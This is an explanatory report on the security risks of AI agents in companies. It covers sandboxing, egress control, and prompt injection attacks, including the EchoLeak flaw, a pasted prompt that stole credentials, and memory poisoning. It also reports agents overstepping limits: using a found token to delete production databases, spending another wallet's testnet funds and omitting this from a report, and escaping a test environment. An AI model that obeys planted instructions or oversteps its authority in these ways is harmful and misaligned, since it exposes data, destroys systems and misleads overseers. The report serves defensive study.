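# Risks to companies from the AI agents they deploy

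## What is an AI agent in a company, and what contains it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools to complete a task. On its own, a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) takes in text and produces text. An agent can also read files, run commands, query databases and send emails, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and file expenses. This work requires access to the company's systems, which creates most of the risk. For example, an agent that can read customer records could leak them, and one that can issue refunds could send money to the wrong person.

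Anthropic (2026), the AI lab that develops the Claude models, told the US standards agency NIST that the term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer Simon Willison's short definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Unlike in ordinary automation, nobody writes the steps in advance. In an example from Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would probably stop at this error. The agent does not have the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

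### One refund, step by step

Take a customer-support agent at an online shop. A customer emails to say that the shop charged her twice for one order.

The email triggers the harness, which is the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and enforces permission rules. The harness combines the company's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, any notes saved from earlier sessions, and the email into one long text, which it sends to the model. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, in which case the customer's words leave the company's network however well the company has isolated the agent. Anthropic says in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that isolation does not change what goes to the model.

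The model replies with a structured request to look up the customer with this email address. The lookup is a tool, meaning a function the agent can call. The model only produces text, so it cannot open the database itself. The harness finds the request in that text, checks it against the permission rules and runs it. In the general version of this process that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness adds each tool result to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

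The lookup tool may well come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic released this standard in 2024 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits and over 950 servers in Claude's directory. A shop can use an MCP server to connect its customer database without writing the connection from scratch, but the server often belongs to someone else.

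The database requires proof of identity, so the request includes an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use an account without a password. This token belongs to a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. The request also needs a network path from the environment where the tool runs to the database, passing through any controls the company has put on outgoing traffic.

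The record shows two charges. The model calls a second tool, which drafts a refund in the payment system. An employee approves the draft, and the loop ends.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. If its token opens one customer's record at a time and its refund tool can only draft, the blast radius is small. If the same model has a token for the whole customer table and a tool that pays out, it can expose every customer. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies, describes a similar hypothetical case. A company adds a third-party scheduling component to its support agent and grants it broad access without much review. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent to reach sensitive account functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and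 refunds.

### Where harm comes from and where to stop it

An attacker can also use the customer's email for prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent reads so that the agent will follow them. For example, the email might include an instruction to attach other customers' records to the reply. The model receives the company's instructions and the email as parts of the same text and cannot reliably distinguish a legitimate instruction from a planted one.

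Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account of the lab's own agent security, sorts harm by its source:

- **User misuse.** An employee directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. Running a destructive command without understanding it counts, and so does telling the agent to skip an annoying check.
- **Model misbehaviour.** The agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Overreach, an action beyond the agent's task or authority with no attacker involved, belongs here.
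- **External attackers.** Somebody outside gets at the agent through its tools, files or network access, by prompt injection or by a conventional attack on the software around the model.

Misbehaviour is the least familiar of these to a security team. In its submission to NIST, Anthropic imagined an agent that is barred from the HR system but works out people's salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent has permission to read all of those documents. Nothing malfunctions and nobody breaks in, so a monitor that looks for intruders would find nothing. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

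The same account lists three places to put defences. The first is the environment, which covers the files, systems and networks the agent can reach. The second is the model, which the vendor can shape through training and the company through standing instructions. Either can also add classifiers, which are smaller models that screen what goes in or comes out. The third is the outside content the model reads, meaning emails, web pages and tool results. A company can scan this content and restrict the tools that bring it in, for instance by making database access read-only.

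### Limits and tendencies

A defence in the model makes harm less likely but does not rule it out. Anthropic reports that, in one test of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The 100-attempt figure is more relevant to a support inbox, since an attacker can send as many emails as they like. A classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions before they run misses about 17% of overeager actions. Written rules are weaker still. The instruction files that Pirch and colleagues examined in four open-source agents often contain security guidance, but only the model applies it, and later text can override it.

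A limit set in the agent's environment does not depend on how the model interprets its input. If the payment system's token never enters the agent's sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whether because of a malicious email, a careless employee or its own mistaken inference. Anthropic points out that the same successful prompt injection has different consequences for an agent in a tight sandbox with narrow tools than for one with broad file access and a store of credentials. Academic security researchers take a similar view. Pirch and colleagues treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user, and Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

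Environmental limits are coarse, though. An agent kept out of the HR system can still infer salaries from files it is allowed to read, and a cap on refunds won't stop a fraudulent refund below the cap. Within these limits, the company relies on the model's judgement or a person's, so the model's trained tendencies still matter.

### Four forms of isolation

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, systems and networks the agent's code can reach. The main types differ in what separates that code from the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must make requests to a kernel, known as "system calls", to open a file or use the network.

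The lightest form of isolation is the operating-system process sandbox. The agent's code runs on the host as an ordinary process, but the kernel restricts what it can do. For example, the kernel may let it write only in one folder and block its network connections. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux work like this. Setup is quick and the slowdown is very small. But the code still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel could let it escape. The developers of gVisor, a rival form of isolation, describe such code as "only one system call away from host compromise".

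A container gives a set of processes its own view of the filesystem, the network and other running programs, but it still shares the host's kernel. An administrator can restrict a container by removing its administrative powers, making its filesystem read-only and disconnecting it from the network. Because a careless administrator may leave out these restrictions, Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates the strength of containers as "setup dependent", while it rates Anthropic's own process sandbox "good" for secure defaults.

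gVisor puts an intercepting kernel around the container. It catches each system call and handles it in its own reimplementation of Linux, so the agent's code never addresses the host's kernel directly. To escape, an attacker would need to exploit a flaw in gVisor and another in the host kernel, and the two share no code. The price is speed. By Anthropic's figures, pure computation hardly slows down and simple system calls take about twice as long, but work that constantly opens and closes files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

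A virtual machine is an isolated computer implemented in software, with its own kernel. Code that takes over this kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Virtual machines traditionally use a lot of memory and start slowly, but Firecracker, a stripped-down type called a microVM, boots in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory.

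This order of strength is approximate. Anthropic gives gVisor and virtual machines the same top rating and warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because much depends on the quality of the hypervisor's code. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on which attacks the company is defending against.

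All four forms of isolation protect the host, but they don't protect anything the company places inside the sandbox with the agent. An attacker who controls an agent in a virtual machine can still use every file and token in that machine. The choice of isolation matters most for a coding agent, which runs programs it has just written. For the support agent, which has two tools and cannot run code, the scope of the database token probably matters more.

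### Egress control and human approval

Egress control limits which outside destinations an agent's environment may contact, and it is enforced outside the agent. Isolation protects the host. Egress control adds a second boundary, which Prasakis treats as separate, to keep data from leaving the sandbox and stop a hijacked agent from attacking others. The usual design blocks all network access except through a single proxy, a relay that the agent cannot reconfigure. The proxy allows only destinations on a preapproved list, called an allowlist, and logs the traffic. It can also add the access token to outgoing requests, so that the agent can use the database without ever holding the token.

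The support agent's allowlist might have three entries: the customer database, the payment system and the model vendor's service. Each entry permits more than it seems to. Anthropic came to see allowing a domain as granting access to every function reachable through it, including file uploads.

Human approval determines whether an action runs, while isolation and egress control restrict what the action can touch once it does. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend mandatory approval at decision points, along with ways to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. Approval becomes less reliable when there are many requests. Claude Code at first asked permission for every file change, command and network connection, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but Anthropic also reports that people paid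 less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. In response, it added a process sandbox where the agent could act without asking, which reduced the number of prompts by 84%.

Human approval works fairly well for refunds, because they come one at a time, a support clerk can judge them, and money paid out is hard to get back. The same clerk could not judge a shell command, so asking her to approve one protects the company very little.

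### Who controls which layer

The company's share of this responsibility depends on where the agent runs. The division below is based on Anthropic's products, which have the most detailed documentation of it.

| Layer | Hosted agent | Agent on an employee's laptop | Agent the company builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its training | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Harness | Vendor | Vendor, with rules the company can impose | Company, often from a vendor's kit |
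| Sandbox | Vendor, unless the company hosts it | Vendor supplies one; company or employee turns it on | Company |
| Egress control | Vendor, unless the company hosts the sandbox | Company | Company |
| Tools, credentials and data | Company | Company and employee | Company |

With a hosted agent, the vendor supplies the loop, sandbox and tool execution. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service for customers who would rather not build these themselves. A customer can also keep the loop at Anthropic and run the tool calls on its own infrastructure, which keeps sensitive files inside its perimeter. OpenAI added local execution to its agent-building kit in April 2026 to meet similar demand, according to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*. Customers who run the tool calls themselves also take on responsibility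 for hardening the sandbox and controlling egress, according to Anthropic's *Security model* for self-hosted sandboxes, which states that Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox image.

On a laptop, it is easy to misjudge how much of an agent is sandboxed. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands the agent runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) stay on the host unless someone puts the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox runtime. Administrators can force the built-in sandbox on through central settings, but Claude Code does not require a container, so a company that wants one has to enforce it with device-management software. Many users seem to have no sandbox at all. In a survey by Prasakis of 68 people who use coding agents,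 fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited mainly through his professional network, a start-up community and his university, and treats the result as anecdotal.

A company that builds its own agent is responsible for nearly everything except the model. Its engineers write the tool definitions, choose how to isolate the agent, run the proxy and decide where to store credentials. Vendors publish guidance on this, which the company can choose whether to follow. Anthropic, for example, recommends keeping credentials outside the agent's boundary and mounting only the directories the task needs, read-only where possible.

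## How do outsiders take control of an agent?

Outsiders take control of agents mainly through prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes direct attacks from indirect ones. In a direct attack, someone typing to the model tries to override the instructions of the company that deployed it. In an indirect attack, the attacker places instructions in outside content such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Indirect attacks are the bigger worry for most companies because the attacker doesn't need an account or any direct contact with the agent. Dehghantanha points out that the agent's user may fetch the malicious text without knowing it.

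### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Ordinary software can handle commands and data separately. Database programmers learned to do this after years of attacks in which people typed database commands into places like a website's search box and the database ran them. The solution was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text, even if it contains a command.

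The harness sends a language model instructions and data together as one text. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it. The harness adds markers to show where the company's instructions end and an email begins, but the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on the model's training. Developers train models to prioritize the company's and the user's instructions over text that arrives through a tool. Models usually do this, but nothing in the software enforces it, so an attacker can keep trying different wordings until the model follows one.

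Developers can't solve this by training the model to ignore every instruction in outside content, because agents often need to act on such instructions. When a customer writes "please refund the second charge," the support agent should act on it. A coding agent that opens a project's setup guide should usually follow the steps. Whether a request is legitimate depends on what the user wanted and whether the writer had any authority to ask, and the text alone often doesn't show either.

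TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes tests of Manus, a general-purpose agent that can read a user's Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent it an email with a hidden prompt, which Manus reported to the user as malicious. The researchers concluded, however, that Manus had been trying to follow the instructions when a separate security mechanism interrupted it. In a later test, the agent ran the researchers' code before warning the user. A patch has since closed that flaw.

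### From planted text to stolen data

Suppose the online shop lets its support agent search the whole customer table and reply to emails by itself. An attacker emails a complaint about a late parcel and adds an instruction to include other customers' names and addresses in the reply. If the attack works, the model issues a search of the customer table, which the permission rules allow, and then writes a reply containing the records. The rules also allow replies, so the harness sends it.

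The agent has permission to take every step in this chain, so the theft is hard to spot later. Anthropic warns that after a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The lab therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, even though inspection slows the agent and misses some attacks.

The attacker doesn't have to choose a particular victim, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden request for the last month of internal messages. An attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and, if the injection works, collect messages from every agent that summarises it.

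Data theft by injection requires three conditions at once:

- The agent can read private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written or altered.
- The agent has some way to send data out.

Outsiders can use prompt injection to steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information outside the company. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If a company removes any one of the three, an injection can no longer steal data, but it can still cause other harm. An agent that reads untrusted content can be made to issue a fraudulent refund or delete a record if it has a tool that can do so.

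All three conditions are broader than they sound. Private data includes any access token or password file the agent can reach. Untrusted content includes documents inside the company's own systems if outsiders can add to them, as they can with support tickets and calendar invitations. Even a tool the company has vetted may bring in malicious text. Anthropic gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub, which can pass every malware check and then load a malicious README file into the text the model reads. Ways to send data out include emails, web requests, comments on public pages and uploads to permitted domains.

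The support agent shows how hard it can be to choose which condition to remove. It has to read strangers' emails, so the shop can't remove the untrusted content. Restricting replies to the sender's address wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker is the sender. That leaves limiting the private data, with a lookup tool that returns only the sender's own records. Anthropic uses a stricter test with two conditions, which treats any agent as exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. This is probably the safer starting rule for a company, since so many actions can carry data out.

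### EchoLeak and the pasted prompt

EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using the company's emails and documents. The attack began with an email from outside, and the employee who received it did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email as background material and follow the instructions in it. Internal information then left the company inside a web address that the employee's software contacted automatically. In normal use, Copilot met all three conditions: it could read the company's files, it read incoming mail, and its answers could trigger a web request. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Another attack made Copilot leak a password in August 2026, according to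 SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic tested a different route, reaching the agent through an employee. One of its researchers emailed the employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine task instructions, but one of the setup steps was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

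Those 25 runs all used the same prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked once somebody had pasted it, not how often employees would fall for the email. But an attacker who can email a whole company needs only one employee to fall for it.

Anthropic's safeguards in the model compare an agent's actions with the user's intent. When a web page tells an agent to send out passwords, a classifier can detect that the user asked for something else. In the February exercise, the request came from the user, in the user's own session, so there was no mismatch to detect. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. In Anthropic's view, only the environment could have stopped this theft, through egress control that blocked the upload or file restrictions that kept Claude from accessing the credentials.

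### How often do attacks succeed?

The results for Claude Opus 4.7 quoted in the opening section come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in attacking AI models and builds tests from the results. Single attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the success rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

These two figures don't quite agree. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, that is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, even though an attacker who adapts should do better than one who doesn't. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since a true rate of 0.06% also rounds to 0.1% and would give 5.8% after 100 attempts.

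The other likely explanation is that the attempts are not independent. If some test scenarios are easy to break and others nearly impossible, most successes will come from the easy ones, and repeated attempts at the hard ones will add few more. Results for an older model show this more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate within 100 would have been 99%, and rounding can't explain a gap that large.

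Clustering makes the average less useful to any one company. An agent that resembles the scenarios that were hard to attack may be safer than 0.1% suggests, and one that resembles the easy scenarios may be much less safe. A company can't tell from the average which kind it has.

Even a true success rate of 0.1% is a problem, because attackers can send many emails at almost no cost. An attacker who sends 1,000 can expect one success on average, and one success is enough to cause serious harm if the agent has a large blast radius. Many companies also run the same model in the same harness, so a message that works against one of them will probably work against others.

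#### Newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on a newer Gray Swan benchmark devoted to indirect injection. It draws on public competitions described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The research team includes staff from Gray Swan, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

Anthropic's version of the benchmark has 37 scenarios in which an attacker uses an injection to try to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing data, destroying it or moving money. Gray Swan filled them with 1,804 attacks from the competitions, choosing ones that worked well across several models. OpenAI's version has 1,810 attacks. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the stated number of attempts.

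| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% | OpenAI |

These results date from September 2026, and Google's entry is from the generation before Gemini 4. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, while OpenAI's figure for Astra is for a version with safeguards on, so the real gap between Astra and the Claude models may be larger than the table shows. Opus 4.7's 5–6% comes from the older benchmark, so it can't be ranked with the other results.

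This benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, so it shows how well a model resists known attacks that other people designed against other models. Anthropic cautions that such tests can give a false sense of security, and it also reports results against Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks during the test. In the hardest version, Shade had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test, and it had 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1 without injection safeguards, 57% of attempts succeeded, and Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With the safeguards on, 13% of attempts succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

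All the attacks that succeeded without the safeguards went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system sends requests to that model when a classifier flags them as possibly involving hacking, which happened to about 64% of requests in the test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks worked. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier determined which requests reached it, so they may have been easier to resist. With this kind of routing, the model a company chose may not be the one that processes the malicious text.

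The results also do not show that one kind of work is reliably safer than another. On the fixed benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where it operated a computer through the screen. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even more vulnerable in such tasks. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. When Shade attacked Fable 5.1, the pattern was reversed, with two of 2,800 attempts succeeding in screen-based tasks and more than half succeeding in coding.

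Anthropic regards Shade as an unrealistically strong opponent, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the agent they are attacking, and repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody notices. Both points are fair for an agent that a company built for itself and watches closely, but they are weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private.

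### Injections that persist or spread

In the attacks described so far, the planted text takes effect in a single session. But many agents save notes for later, such as a user's preferences, a summary of a document or a method that worked. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save something false or malicious, which the harness then loads in later sessions.

The support agent might read an email claiming that the shop has agreed to refund certain customers without the usual checks. If it saves this as company policy, the next session starts with the false policy in its notes. According to Anthropic, this is hard to catch because any scan of the email happened long ago, and the agent now seems to be reasoning normally from information it trusts. Deleting the email leaves the note in place, so the company has to find and remove the note itself. An agent can also corrupt its memory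 without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled.

Anthropic treats standing instruction files, shared work folders and the saved state of long-running or scheduled agents as memory too. A company's document search is a similar target. Dehghantanha cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer an agent's answers, and notes that the effect may appear only when someone asks a question that brings up those documents. Anthropic expects that classifiers that check an agent's saved material at the start of each session will need to become more common.

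Injections can also pass from one agent to another. Companies often have a main agent hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which can improve security. For example, a sub-agent might read a risky web page and return only a few structured facts, so that the main agent never reads the page. But the main agent may trust the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page, because the report came from inside the system. Anthropic warns that an attacker who controls the report gains that extra trust. Dehghantanha notes that injected instructions could also tell an agent to copy them into its output, where the next agent will read them.

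OpenAI has tested whether its models follow instructions from unknown agents. It gave each model a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board and no internet connection. Posts on the board urged the model to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use. The test also doesn't cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same harness. OpenAI has seen such communication in internal testing, and this is the arrangement a company is most likely to have.

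Planted text may reach agents that nobody had considered. After the February exercise, Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Somebody then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if any agent picked up the prompt.

### What have attackers done so far?

Most of the public evidence comes from researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic told NIST that the threats it described, including prompt injection and memory poisoning, came from its own research and test attacks, not from observed incidents. It thought most attackers still made more money from phishing and ransomware, but expected this to change. In July, four research teams compromised agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). Their targets included Claude's Chrome extension, and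 one attack used memory poisoning.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that by August criminals were developing injection tools to use against AI agents. This goes beyond what Anthropic described in March, although developing tools doesn't mean criminals can use them successfully.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a successful injection can leave only permitted actions in the logs. A company might lose data this way and never find out how, or never notice the loss.

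### Are better models solving the problem?

There is a good case that agents are becoming more resistant to prompt injection. In late 2025, security specialists had little evidence to counter Bruce Schneier's claim that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A single strong attack got past Opus 4.5 about one time in twenty. On the current Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack gets past Fable 5.1 less than one time in a thousand. The tests differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large change. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that Opus 5's resistance to injection excited him more than any of its other test scores (quoted in Willison, 2026).

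OpenAI's models have improved quickly too. The company's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI reports that the rate fell to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, which may be why the improvement on Gray Swan's attacks was smaller, though still substantial, at about threefold.

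Safeguards around the model can also block attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 2.64% of the attempts succeeded. With auto mode, none did. Auto mode checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them and separately screens the actions the model proposes, so an attacker has to get past both checks. The attacks were written for an older model, so new ones might have succeeded more often.

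A low success rate does not limit the damage a successful attack can do. A company told that fewer than one in a thousand attacks succeed may give its agent access it would otherwise have withheld, and the attacks that still succeed then do more damage. Anthropic says that in its own use of agents, better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' capabilities and access. The low rates are also averages over known attacks. When Shade could train on the scenarios and try again, it succeeded in nearly all of them.

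Better models stop most casual attacks and make serious ones harder, so a company has good reason to avoid old or cheap models for agents that read outside content. But the figures don't justify giving an agent all three of the conditions for theft when the company can't risk losing the data. Some designs keep those conditions apart, so that safety doesn't depend on the model spotting every attack. Even a model that recognised every instruction planted in web pages and emails could have sent out the credentials in February, because that instruction came from the employee it was working for.

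## What damage do agents do without an attacker?

An agent can delete a database or expose customer records when nobody is attacking it. Overreach typically begins when the agent meets an obstacle, such as a rejected password or a blocked command. It then gets past the obstacle using other access it has, although nobody said it could. In effect, it treats the request to finish the task as permission to do whatever finishing requires.

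Suppose the online shop's refund tool rejects a refund because the order is more than 30 days old. A clerk would refuse the customer or ask a manager. If the support agent also has a tool for correcting mistakes in orders, it could change the order date and request the refund again. The permission rules would allow both calls, the customer would get her money, and the log would show a completed task.

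OpenAI monitors its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It attributes most of the agent's misbehaviour to overeagerness and permissive reading, in which the model assumes that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI also tested how models respond to obstacles by starting them partway through office tasks, just after they had met a barrier such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off outside safeguards that might have blocked the workarounds.

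### Error, misread scope and disregard

After an incident, a company needs to know how the agent went wrong, because the remedies differ. The agent may have made a plain error while doing the job its user set, such as running the wrong command or giving bad advice. It may have misread its scope and taken an action that wasn't part of the task, for example by deleting live data that it mistook for test data. Or it may have crossed a limit that its own reasoning had mentioned. Clearer labels and instructions can prevent a misreading, but they help less when the agent already had the rule.

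Real incidents often mix these. At Meta in March 2026, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. According to The Information, the agent then posted its answer on the forum without approval. An employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for about two hours staff could see sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. Meta classed this as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1* reports the company's position that nobody mishandled user data and that the agent took no technical action beyond posting.

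The agent overreached by posting without approval and gave bad advice by mistake, but a person made the change that exposed the data. Meta's defence is accurate but incomplete, because an agent that can only write text can still cause a data exposure if people with more access act on what it writes.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment, separate from the live system that customers use, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Gizmochina reports that it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to the cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle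 I was given'*.

An AI coding agent reportedly deleted PocketOS's entire database. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them, according to Chandler (2026) in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, but its token worked in every environment and Railway didn't ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest usable copy was about three months old. PocketOS was down for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

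The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, which would make this mainly a case of misread scope. The founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on the systems around the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Most of these details come from Crane's own post. He is probably right about the size of the loss, because with a token that worked only in the test environment, the same wrong guess would have destroyed test data.

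In the best-known case, from July 2025, an agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had told it to freeze the code. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, since the agent could still write to the database.

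This looks like knowing disregard, because Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent apologized for "a catastrophic failure on my part", but that doesn't prove it knowingly disregarded him, because a model replying to an angry user could write an equally fluent apology whatever the cause. The agent's other statements were unreliable too. It told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data.

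An incident at OpenAI provides better evidence of disregard, because the company kept the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. In June 2026 a research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. To finish, it had to pay a fee in worthless test currency, but nobody had given it a funded wallet. It searched 362 addresses that anyone could open with publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough of the currency and spent it. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that the model considered the question of permission in its reasoning, then judged the spending acceptable because the phrase was public and the currency had no value.

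The model reported the task as complete without mentioning the borrowed wallet, and OpenAI found out three months later. The money was worthless, but an agent could make the same argument for using a colleague's unused account or a customer's unclaimed credit. In a far more serious case that July, OpenAI agents left a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

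### When only the model changes

A company usually reviews an agent's permissions before deployment and again when somebody asks for new ones. Anthropic found that these reviews can miss a change in what the agent does. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's engineers respond to incidents. It could read production logs, use the company's Slack to open a channel and run the response, and draft a document about the incident afterwards. It could not edit or delete anything, or contact the outside world.

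Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, asks four questions about every proposed agent: what untrusted content it reads, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how much damage it could do, and how well the company can observe it. This agent did well, since its inputs were all internal and every action went into the security team's logs. The worst outcome the reviewers could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that few people could read.

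In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 without changing its tools, permissions or prompts. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause before the engineer on call arrived. In its reasoning, it noted that it had done what it was asked, then raised the possibility of fixing the problem itself. It couldn't change code, so it sent a Slack message to another internal agent that could, and asked for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

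This caused no harm, and Anthropic has since made such requests a regular part of its incident response. But nobody had asked the agent to arrange a repair. With a less careful second agent, or without the human review, an untested change could have reached production during an outage.

The agent could still only read logs, send messages and draft documents, as the reviewers had listed. But the effect of a message depends on who reads it and what they can do, and one reader could write code. Opus 4 could probably have used that reader's tools before the upgrade, but it had not. The newer model did, and the reviewers had considered only the agent's own tools.

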